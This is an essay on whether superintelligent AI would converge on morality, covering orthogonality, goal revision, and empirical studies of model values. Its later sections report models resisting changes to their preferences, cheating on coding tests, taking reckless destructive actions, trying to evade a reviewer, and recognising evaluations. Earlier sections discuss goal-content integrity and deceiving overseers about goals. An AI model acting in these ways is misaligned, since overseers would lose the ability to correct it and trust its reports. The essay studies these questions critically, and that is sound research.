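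The effect of uncertainty also depends on the machine's goal. Bostrom observes that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An agent with goals like ours may already have most of what it wants, so it has little reason to risk punishment for more. A machine that values galaxies in proportion to their number would be indifferent between the two options, and it would have as much reason to risk punishment for each extra galaxy as for the last.

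Bostrom also warns that some prudential reasons might disappear as an agent learns more. An agent that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak, and it may lose that reason if it learns that it is strong. A superintelligence might never be certain that nobody stronger exists, since it could be in a simulation whose makers hide from it. But it could become confident enough to stop worrying about them.

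### Commitments that others can check

Armstrong's remark applies to an AI that cooperates only as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom describes how an agent that others won't deal with because they don't trust it could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them verify that it has done so. It would then keep its promises even when doing so no longer served its other goals.

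A machine has a reason to bind itself only while it still needs something from others. Suppose it will be as strong as we are for a certain number of rounds, after which it could get 5 a round by fighting. If we foresee this, we won't trust it, and both sides will fight from the beginning unless it binds itself. If it binds itself to equal terms, it gets 3 instead of 1 in each early round and 3 instead of 5 in each later one. It gains from doing so if the early rounds together count for more than all the later ones. This takes seven early rounds with a discount factor δ of 0.9, and 69 with δ at 0.99. Patience helps equals to cooperate, but it makes this machine less willing to bind itself, because a patient machine gives more weight to the long period when it will be stronger.

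We would also have to be able to check the commitment. Machines that could read one another's code might be able to check each other's commitments, but people can't yet read an AI's final goals from its code with any confidence, and a superintelligence could try to deceive us about them.

Verifiable commitments can also make it easier to exploit someone. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, players in one role of an unequal repeated game could choose how likely they were to cooperate. Some used strategies designed to get more than mutual cooperation would. Those who still cooperated often enough got more cooperation from partners who could see the chosen probability than from partners who saw only the outcomes. A superintelligence could similarly prove that it would always leave us slightly better off than a war would, but never more than slightly.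 We would do best to accept, unless we had secured better terms while it still needed us.

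## Whether an intelligent agent would revise its own final goals

A machine that keeps its promises to us only while they help it make paperclips would be much safer if it came to care about something better. People do change what they care about, as when they lose faith in a cause, leave a career they once lived for or come to love a child they didn't plan to have. Someone who expects a superintelligence to become moral can argue that it would be at least as good as we are at asking whether its aims are worth having.

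### Müller and Cannon's charge

The usual argument that AI could wipe us out has two premises, that people may build a superintelligence nobody can control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think both premises are true but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities at a much higher level, while in the second, the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to do so too.

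Müller and Cannon then ask whether the argument would work if "intelligence" had one meaning throughout. If the machine has only instrumental intelligence, it may not be dangerous. A program can play chess better than any human without any information about the world beyond the board. To threaten us, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, or that it could win by killing its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside the "frame" of chess. But a machine that can widen the frame this far could presumably widen it further and ask whether winning at chess matters. They think any line between the thoughts it can and can't have "seems to be arbitrary".

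They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a machine able to take over the world would have to be more like the general.

Müller and Cannon claim that defenders of orthogonality have to explain why a generally intelligent agent would not revise its goals, given that we sometimes revise ours. They don't claim that a superintelligence would be sure to treat us well. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept these arguments.

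### What the machine would judge its goals by

Häggström replies to four explanations that Müller and Cannon consider for why a machine might keep pursuing its original goals. It might be unable to reflect on them, it might be able to reflect but not do so, it might reflect without ever revising them, or it might revise them but not act on the new ones. Häggström denies that it would be unable to reflect, because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever humans can. He also denies that it would fail to act on its new goals, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to bring about. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals, but his main reply is that reflection would rarely lead to revision.

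Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximizer to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for deciding which goal is better is the number of paperclips. Let V(*h*) be the number of paperclips it expects if it adopts the final goal *h*. It will switch to preserving ecosystems only if V(ecosystems) > V(paperclips). If it expects a trillion paperclips from keeping its goal and a few thousand from switching, it will keep its goal, which is the right answer by its own standard. As Dung argues, the ability to reconsider a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to change it.

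This also explains why the line that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary falls where it does. In one of their examples, a general gives up a battle because she wants to win the war. In another, an adult lets a child win at chess, presumably because he cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game. Both give up one aim for another that matters more to them. A paperclip maximizer can do the same when it closes a mine or calls off an invasion. But nothing matters more to it than paperclips, so it has no reason of this kind to give them up. Häggström concludes that the argument about AI risk needs only instrumental intelligence, as long as it covers enough subjects.

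The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a clever machine built to make paperclips couldn't recognize that ecosystems are worth more by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that a machine that did this never had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worth more by that measure, and then to pursue that instead.

This answer is consistent, but it rules out by definition that an agent could abandon its final goal because it finds the goal unworthy. A critic can then ask whether every highly intelligent agent would have an open-ended goal like the one Häggström describes. Häggström admits that his answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine could have a stable goal of making paperclips, which would be false if moral truth moved every sufficiently intelligent agent. So his argument describes what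 a superintelligence with a settled goal would do. Convincing someone who doubts that such an agent is possible takes a different argument, such as Armstrong's about connecting an oracle to a paperclip-making AI.

### Reasons to keep a goal and reasons to change it

An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to stop anyone, including itself, from changing them. Bostrom calls this aim goal-content integrity and lists it among the instrumental goals that almost any intelligent agent would have. He thinks it is in a sense more basic than survival, since a program that can copy itself can lose one copy while the others go on pursuing the same goal. The argument covers only final goals, because an agent will change its instrumental goals whenever it finds better means.

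Bostrom describes four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

- Social signalling: others can see its goals and will treat it better if it has different ones, as when it adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that they will trust it.
- Social preferences: others care what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- Preferences about its own goals: it wants to become an agent that values something in particular, such as compassion.
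- Storage costs: part of its goal takes up more memory or processing than that part is worth.

For the last case, suppose a paperclip maximizer has a rule for counting clips made of an exotic alloy. The rule has a one-in-a-million chance of ever mattering, and would then add 1,000 paperclips. Keeping it therefore adds 0.001 paperclips on average, so if the memory it occupies could be used to make even one paperclip, the machine should delete the rule.

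In a more dramatic example from Häggström, a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and reads its code. It offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if the captive adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. Otherwise it will smash the captive and destroy every paperclip it finds. V(ecosystems) is then greater than V(paperclips), so the captive rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that the example seems to fail for agents that follow functional decision theory, a controversial theory designed partly to protect agents from blackmail. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which he wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, has more cases of this kind.

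The exceptions show that intelligent agents can change their final goals for good reasons, but not that the changes would tend towards morality. The stronger AI could just as easily have demanded cruelty, and a machine that wants to become compassionate already cares about compassion.

A machine may also fail to keep its goals even though it tries to, for example by making a mistake while rewriting itself. There is no reason to expect such accidents to lead machines to a shared morality.

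### Petersen's argument from vague goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that a paperclip maximizer could know exactly what its goal is, as the discussion so far has assumed. It would need to know whether staples count as paperclips, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, too flimsy to use without snapping, or impossible for anyone to use because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so a machine with even a slightly abstract goal would have to work out for itself what the goal was.

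It is hard to see how a machine could revise its own final goal, because of a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If it changes the goal for a reason, that reason depends on a further standard, which must have been its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

Petersen's solution comes from specificationism, the view that we can reason about our ends by making vague ones more precise. A man who wants a happy life and decides that this means having close friends has not swapped one goal for another. He has asked which way of filling in "happy" fits best with everything else he believes and wants. Petersen thinks this standard of coherence has enough content to guide the man's reasoning, but is too formal to be another goal. A machine could use it too, and he argues that it would lead the machine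 to ethics:

1. To act coherently over time, the machine has to cooperate with its future selves.
2. Programs can copy and split themselves, so there is no sharp line between the machine's future selves and its descendants. It will treat all of them as its successors.
3. The machine is itself the successor of the people who designed it. To work out its own goal, it has to consider theirs, and they wanted paperclips that people could use.
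4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either. Even if a mad scientist built the machine, it will end up considering everyone's goals.
5. Looking for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals is ethical reasoning, or close to it, and a superintelligence would be extremely good at it.

In 2016 Petersen thought there was about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical in this way. He allowed that a machine might have a goal so simple and precise that it needed no interpretation, such as making clips of a certain alloy, shape and size. If so, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble". In *Machines learning values* (2020), he described the comfort his earlier paper offered as "pretty cold".

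Wolfhart Totschnig follows Petersen in arguing that "paper clip" gives a machine no fully objective measure to maximize. A commentary on his paper *Fully Autonomous AI* points out that Bostrom clearly has in mind a machine with a rigid and well-defined notion of a paperclip. Both can be right, since a goal that is vague in English may be exact in a machine's code, even if the designers meant something else.

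### Whether coherence leads to a shared morality

The third step is the least convincing. A machine plans for its successors because they will carry out its goal, but that gives it no reason to care what its predecessors wanted. A woman may know that her parents raised her to take over the farm, and this may explain a lot about her, but it doesn't settle what she wants to do with her life.

The designers' intentions would matter to the machine if its goal referred to them. Petersen discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values Bostrom has described in an envelope. The machine would guess what the values were and update its guesses as it learned more about Bostrom. In the meantime it would be reluctant to harm us, since that would probably violate them. Its beliefs about the goal would change, but the goal itself would not. This is a promising way to build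 a machine, but our safety would depend on the values in the envelope, and a sadist could build the same machine with different values.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality or of our instructions, since current language models already understand morality well. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which a machine causes a catastrophe because it misunderstands an instruction to make paperclips. It supports Petersen's argument less, because a machine could know exactly which paperclips its designers meant and still have the goal of making 20-nanometre ones.

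The fourth step also needs more support. Noon differs from midnight even though there is no sharp line between day and night. Similarly, a machine that finds no sharp line between its goals and ours could still give ours less weight the further they are from its own, and coherence alone doesn't determine how much weight to give them.

An example that Petersen uses for another purpose shows why this matters. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, had to choose between a job at Harvard and one at Columbia, and he and his wife scored both on ten objectives. Petersen imagines that there were only three:

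| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If the Raiffas give the objectives weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Both choices are coherent. Petersen thinks that some ways of combining the objectives really are better than others for the Raiffas, and he may be right. But if so, they are better because of something about the Raiffas. A machine that cares a thousand times as much about a paperclip as about a person's life could also have a coherent plan.

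Petersen accepts that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake, because coherence has to satisfy aims the agent already has. He had also acknowledged Gibbard's objection to a related theory, an objection based on a coherent Caligula like Street's. Coherence reasoning would therefore give each agent a more coherent version of its original aims. Agents would share a morality only if they started with similar aims, or with aims that referred to the same people.

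Tidying could still reduce the range of goals that last. A machine can't settle on a goal that both demands and forbids tiny paperclips, for example. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals until it comes to rest. If orthogonality is true, it could come to rest almost anywhere. If moral truth motivates every intelligent agent, there is only one resting place. There might also be more than one resting place but far fewer than orthogonality implies, and designers would then have to start the machine somewhere that leads to a good one. Petersen's argument gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. But a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible as long as a precise goal of making paperclips is among the resting places.

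### What human changes of heart show

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do revise their deepest aims. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who begins *A Christmas Carol* caring only about money and ends it spreading good cheer. Scrooge may have gained a new final goal, or he may always have wanted to be happy and learned that money wasn't the way. Petersen is willing to say that Scrooge learned a new final value in either case.

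Bostrom discusses people who don't like children much but decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. They seem to be choosing a new final goal in advance. He suggests that they may already want to be the kind of person who cares about someone else, or may want the experience of being a parent, which includes coming to love the child.

Häggström thinks that we change our goals so readily because we don't know clearly what we want. We try out different goals until one suits us, and other people can easily influence us in the meantime. This explanation is plausible for some changes, such as a student's third choice of career, but less plausible for a man who knows that he wants revenge, thinks hard about it for years and decides to forgive.

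Dung gives two other replies. The first is that we could count only basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as human final goals, and nobody gives those up. But it is odd to think that a mother loves her daughter only as a means to food or air, and hunger strikers show that other aims can override even a basic drive. The second and better reply is that training may fix an AI's goals by a process that doesn't depend on its reasoning, even if human goals depend on human reasoning. Orthogonality might then be false of humans but true of AIs.

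The most important difference is that people start with many competing motives. Scrooge had once loved his sister and been engaged to be married, and the ghosts made him feel those attachments again. When a person reflects, one motive can gain strength at the expense of another, and she may end up wanting something very different without needing a motive from outside. The human case therefore shows that intelligent minds can change profoundly by thinking, but it is weak evidence about a mind with only one final goal. It also doesn't show that such changes make people more moral. A recruit whom extremists have persuaded to stop pitying their victims has also revised a deep aim, perhaps after much reading and careful thought.

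Real AIs may resemble us more than they resemble a paperclip maximizer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* criticises the usual view of an agent with one overriding goal, noting that the texts used to train AI express a wide variety of human goals and values that no single utility function could capture. If superintelligences develop from systems like these, they might start with many motives, some of them kind, which they could use to revise their aims. Which motives prevailed would depend on how strong each was at the start, as it did with Raiffa's objectives. If a machine then settled on one goal, it would have Bostrom's reason to protect it, whether the goal was good or bad.

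### What would count as evidence

Researchers could give many AI systems very different final goals, let them rewrite those goals, and compare the results. If the systems converged on the same goal, and the more capable ones moved further towards it, this would be strong evidence that intelligence leads agents to shared ends. If each system instead ended up with a more precise version of its original goal, this would support the view that reflection only clarifies the goals an agent starts with. As in the deliberation experiments, researchers would have to rule out agreement that came only from learning from human writing.

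The standard view predicts that an AI will give up a final goal only when it gains by doing so, as the captive at Mount Kebnekaise did, or when something goes wrong. A system that knowingly gave up its only goal, expecting to achieve less of it as a result, would count against that view. A defender could always say afterwards that the system must have had a hidden open-ended goal, as Häggström said of Lindenfors's machine. For a fair test, both sides would have to agree beforehand on the system's goal.

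Experiments on trained models can test whether more capable systems try harder to stop people from changing their goals. If the systems do, that would be evidence of goal-content integrity, but not evidence that their goals are bad, because a kind machine would also resist people who wanted to make it cruel.

The most useful evidence from humans would come from people who lack the motive in question. If adults who had never cared about anyone else began to care after studying ethics, and had nothing to gain from it, their new concern would be hard to explain as an old motive getting stronger. If they only became better at talking about ethics, they would be like Dung's amoral professor of moral philosophy.

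## Whether the AI systems people build tend towards human morality

Someone can accept that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could exist and would protect its goal, but expect that nobody will ever build one. Few people want to build an immoral AI, and the methods that make AI systems intelligent may also tend to make them moral. The claim that the systems people build tend towards human morality is compatible with the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis, but not with the independence reading if intelligence is what makes the systems moral. It would be reassuring if true, because it is about the systems we will live with. Researchers can partly test it on existing systems.

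### Learning about people and learning ethics

*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton 2020) contains the most detailed argument that morality and intelligence develop together. Railton suspects that there is a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to things like harm and unfairness. If so, removing a machine's ethical sensitivity would seriously damage its general ability to solve problems. By contrast, if engineers added ethical principles to a machine that was already intelligent, someone could presumably remove them without making it less able.

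His main evidence is how children learn. Infants learn a great deal by predicting what will happen next, and other people are the most important thing for them to predict. By nine months they can work out someone's goal from what she does, and later they grasp that other people may want and believe different things. A child who assumed that everyone shared her own mind would make bad predictions, so she learns to represent other people's concerns as theirs, which ethics also requires. Infants also have to trust people before they have proof that they should, or they would never have the experiences that teach them whom to trust. In their second year, toddlers will help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward. Three- and four-year-olds will resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

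Adults seem to use the same understanding of people when they make moral judgements. Railton asked his students about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In one case, you can stop it by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and die. In another, you can save the five by waving them off the track, but another worker will follow your gesture, step onto the track and die. Between 60% and 70% said you should not beckon, while 70% to 90% said you should wave. Most would also trust a roommate less if he had beckoned, but not if he had waved. Railton infers that the students were considering what kind of person would do each thing, though he treats these classroom polls as only suggestive.

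He also cites research in which psychopaths had trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad consequences, even for themselves. Manipulative people can be clever and successful, but he points out that they exploit communities that others have built.

All this makes it plausible that a machine good at predicting people would be good at recognising what matters to them, but it doesn't show that the machine would care. Railton thinks a machine could empathize without feeling anything if it modelled people's goals skilfully and gave those goals weight in its own decisions. Learning to predict people encourages only the modelling. The research on psychopaths doesn't settle the matter either, because a disorder could damage both moral concern and self-control without either depending on the other.

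Children also start with a disposition to cooperate, and a machine might not have one unless its designers provided it. Railton suggests that designers should provide this disposition and let machines learn by working with people. That is a promising way to build a moral machine, and his argument gives some reason to hope that the machine's morality would be hard to remove. It gives much less reason to expect machines built in other ways to be moral.

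### Whether knowledge improves goals

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, bases a similar hope on history. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it normally takes effort to separate intelligence from good goals so completely. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", because he thinks the angle between intelligence and goals is large but less than the 90 degrees at which orthogonal lines meet. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that it led to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. If knowledge makes people better, he argues, we shouldn't assume it would leave an AI's goals unchanged.

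Aaronson also regards the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted more intelligent people, while the academics who supported Hitler were mostly mediocre, with a few exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg. But this is evidence about which side intelligent people joined, not about whether intelligence made them good. Many of the scientists who helped the Allies were Jewish, and the Nazis would have persecuted them whatever their morals. The side he considers more moral also included Stalin's Soviet Union.

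The history of education is better evidence, but it is about people, who start with human sympathies. Learning what slaves suffer can change the mind of someone who already dislikes suffering. Aaronson's prediction about AI also depends on the AI's initial goals. He thinks a superintelligence wouldn't kill us for our iron if one of its goals was to pursue and apply wisdom.

### Starting from human writing

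An AI that learns from human writing might start with something like human sympathies. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in many documents, and to do this well they have to learn how people judge one another. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports moral categories in the internal activity of such models, although nobody had explicitly taught them those categories. Aaronson writes that it is hard to say what ChatGPT's single goal would be.

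Human writing expresses both good and bad values, however, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue a murderer's manifesto as well as a saint's letters. Starting within the range of human values therefore rules out some very strange goals but still allows cruel ones. English text also leans towards the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

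After this stage, companies train their models further, often by rewarding the answers that people rate highly. As Dung points out, engineers can train a system to maximize almost any reward. If the reward determines the system's goal, engineers could use the same method to make a skilled system that is either kind or cruel.

Dung claims only that this gives us some reason to think that a superintelligence's goals would be independent of its intelligence. He admits that it is harder to identify the final goal of a system that learned in other ways, and some philosophers deny that a system trained only to predict has goals. Language models also get much of their ability from human writing, so someone who expects AI to be moral can reply that nobody has yet shown that a system could acquire the same ability without also absorbing human attitudes. The reply is reasonable, but the hope for moral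 AI then depends on which attitudes the models have absorbed.

### Whether models' preferences grow more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared the preferences of 23 language models of very different sizes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had each model choose between pairs of them. From these choices they estimated how much utility each event had for the model. They treated the utility of an event *x* as a random quantity with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), so the probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

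P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model will choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of cases. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models' lists of utilities are exactly proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. This similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on a broad test of academic knowledge, and this held for different families of models.

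Some of the shared preferences are reassuring. Larger models were generally more opposed to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion. But they were also more opposed to having their preferences changed, and their political preferences clustered on the left. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model might deny such a bias if asked directly. Models can therefore agree with one another on preferences that most people would find appalling.

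These results are about choices between sentences, which may be a poor guide to what a model would do. The researchers found some connection between these choices and the models' answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time, though this still tests what models write rather than what they do.

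Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models become more alike because they learn from overlapping text. Another of their findings supports this. When they offered models a choice between money now and more money later, the choices of larger models fitted hyperbolic discounting better, and people also tend to discount in this way. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but take the £100 once the 30 days have passed. This is usually considered a weakness because it makes people abandon their plans. If greater intelligence alone were shaping the models' preferences, we would expect it to weaken this habit, so the influence of human writing explains the result more easily.

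Retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly also reduced its political bias, even in situations that the training had not included. This suggests that a model's preferences depend heavily on what its trainers choose.

### Whether capable models judge as people do

AI models can become more similar to one another in their moral judgements while becoming less similar to humans. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The descriptions included a teenager laughing at an amputee and an employee joking with competitors about his company's poor results.

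The models and the Americans broadly agreed about which kinds of behaviour were worse. But the models were harsher about cruelty, unfairness and violations of liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the average American in their judgements.

Aaronson might welcome this trend, because he thinks education broadens empathy. But models from the same company also tended to give similar answers, which suggests that a company's methods matter as well as a model's capability. Kirgis suggests, for example, that companies train their models to be honest, and that honesty often conflicts with loyalty. He calls his results preliminary because he used few questions and one sample of people. He also couldn't determine which stage of training caused the differences.

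Other tests use the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models do better on these dilemmas, but only slowly. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of 0.10, so a model a thousand times larger would change the measure by a factor of only about two (1,000^0.1). Larger models also varied less. The paper leaves open whether the models are approaching a common morality or just becoming more consistent.

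*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a comparison of 51 models on the same dilemmas, in which proprietary models tended to reason like utilitarians, while open-source models tended to follow rules about duty. If capability alone determined a model's morality, it would be odd for its answers to depend on whether it was open-source. The split is easier to explain if the two groups received different training.

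### How little training can change a model

If Railton is right, it should be hard to remove ethical sensitivity from an intelligent system. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that it can be surprisingly easy to change how a language model behaves. They took well-behaved models and trained them further on a narrow task. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broader bad behaviour largely disappeared, so the models were apparently responding to what the code implied about its author's intentions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code didn't cause the bad behaviour either.

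This effect is called emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI reproduced it by reinforcement learning as well as by training on examples, and in models that had received no safety training (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They compared the models' internal activity before and after the narrow training and found patterns that resembled characters, the most influential of which was a "toxic persona".

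The character seems to exist before the narrow training begins. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful training drew on the same small set of directions in a model's internal activity. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly bad behaviour from 27.7% to zero. Strengthening them in a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that they could predict how well or badly a model would answer a question after narrow training from its activity on that question beforehand.

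One natural interpretation is that a model learns from human writing how many sorts of people behave, and that further training selects among them. This supports the idea that models start within the human range, which is limited comfort because that range includes villains. A good character seems to be about as easy to restore as to corrupt. Wang and colleagues repaired the misaligned models with a few hundred harmless examples. A second-hand summary from Sulat reports that reinforcement learning for traits such as truthfulness and humility improved a model on 44 of 53 tests. Training on conversations about health alone also reduced deception elsewhere. Virtues may therefore occur together in these models, as vices do, but that doesn't make training more likely to produce virtues.

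Emergent misalignment doesn't quite refute Railton's hypothesis. He predicts that a machine that lost its ethical abilities would lose other abilities too. The misaligned models could still write fluent answers, but researchers would have to test whether they had become worse at science or long-term planning. His hypothesis is also about systems that acquired their ethics by living and working with others, which these models hadn't done.

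### Whether newer models behave better

AI companies test new models' abilities and risks and publish the results in system cards. In these tests, more capable models have often behaved better. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its developers intended, but did less well than the company's more capable recent models. According to *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that can't be solved honestly, and the earlier Opus 4.6 cheated on 45%. When the instructions discouraged cheating, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

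OpenAI reports a similar improvement. According to its *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer of its actions, whereas Sol tried in 5% of cases.

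The improvement isn't steady, however. Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic found about the same overall rate of misbehaviour and increases in some kinds. The later Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to do what a user wanted, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. The model may have recognised only that it was breaking a rule, without making a moral judgement. Still, it is a real case of a system doing something it can tell is out of bounds, as Dung imagines a superintelligence might.

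Better behaviour may also come from better training rather than greater intelligence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company has since strengthened its safeguards, and that it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and respect safety restrictions more reliably. Newer models usually differ from older ones in both capability and training, so we can't tell by comparing them how much each contributed to the better behaviour.

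A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra recognised tests more often than earlier models did. Apollo concluded, as Transformer reports, that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it is aligned. To see why, suppose we think a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model that can't recognise the test passes 20% of the time, a pass should raise our confidence that the model is aligned from 50% to 83% (0.99/(0.99 + 0.20)). If a misaligned model that recognises the test passes 95% of the time, a pass should raise our confidence only to 51%.

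Even a real fall in how often models misbehave may not make us safer. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes Anthropic's judgement that the risk from that model's misbehaviour was "very low, but higher" than for models before Mythos Preview. If a model misbehaves half as often but people give it ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many incidents, and a more capable model can do more damage in each one.

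### Three explanations for agreement

If capable models do come to share decent values, there are at least three possible explanations:

- Similar training: the models learned from much the same text, and their developers wanted much the same behaviour.
- A tendency of intelligence: as systems become more capable, they move towards certain values whatever their training.
- Moral truth: capable systems work out what is really right and come to act on it.

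If similar training explains the agreement, a careless or malicious developer could still build a superintelligence with terrible values. If intelligence itself tends to produce certain values, that developer's system would be affected too, but the result might be something other than morality, such as a strong desire not to be changed.

Comparing today's models can't settle this, because they share so much of their training. Researchers would have to deliberately train systems on different values. They could use one design to build several families of models, each with small and large members. One family might be trained to put loyalty and obedience first, another to care as much about animals as about people, and another to approve of cruelty to outsiders. All of them would learn the same science and mathematics.

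The differences would have to be present from the start of training, because families fine-tuned from copies of one existing model would all inherit the characters that model had already learned. The researchers would need to filter or rewrite the training text for each family, which would be difficult because moral attitudes appear in history, fiction and even advice about cooking. They would then compare how the families behave at each level of capability, preferably in situations that the models don't recognise as tests.

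| Explanation | Differences between families as capability rises | What the most capable models would agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training | Stay about the same | Only what their training had in common |
| A tendency of intelligence | Shrink | Possibly anything, moral or not |
| Moral truth | Shrink | Views that they can defend with good reasons, even against their training |

The experiment would also test Railton's hypothesis. If the cruel family needed much more training to become good at planning and science, or stopped improving, that would be evidence that ethical and general learning are connected. If it learned as quickly as the others, the connection would look like a feature of human development.

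Moral truth and a tendency of intelligence would be the hardest explanations to tell apart, because nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check the models against. One partial test would be to train a family of models on text in which slavery is only ever defended. If the more capable models came to condemn slavery, for reasons they could not have copied, that would give moral realism some support. But those models might have found in the text the same sympathies that led people to condemn slavery, such as a slave owner's love for his own children, and extended them to enslaved people.

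Human sympathies may not be evidence of moral truth either. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses how evolutionary debunking arguments affect AI alignment. In the usual version of these arguments, natural selection gave us moral feelings because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and would have done so whether or not the feelings were accurate. If that is right, a machine that agrees with us might only have inherited our ancestors' useful habits. To find evidence of moral truth, researchers would need agreement among systems that didn't get their values from us, which is hard to arrange because nearly everything we could teach them was written by humans.

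The comparison would be most informative about superintelligence if the models were very capable, but that would require building a very capable machine that approves of cruelty. Researchers could start with small models and see whether the families grow closer as the models get larger. This would be much safer, but a trend among small models might not continue among large ones.

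## Why agreement on a few moral points would not secure a good future

Thin convergence is agreement on only a few moral points. For example, the machines people build might, for whatever reason, come to agree with us that suffering is bad and that health and freedom are good, and act on these beliefs. This would be much better than no agreement, but whether it would be enough depends on what we want from the future.

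### Two standards of success

We might only want to avoid catastrophe, so that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control of its future. Or we might want a near-best future, one almost as good as any we could achieve. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) separates these goals into two questions: how likely we are to avoid a catastrophe this century, and how good we should expect the future to be if we do.

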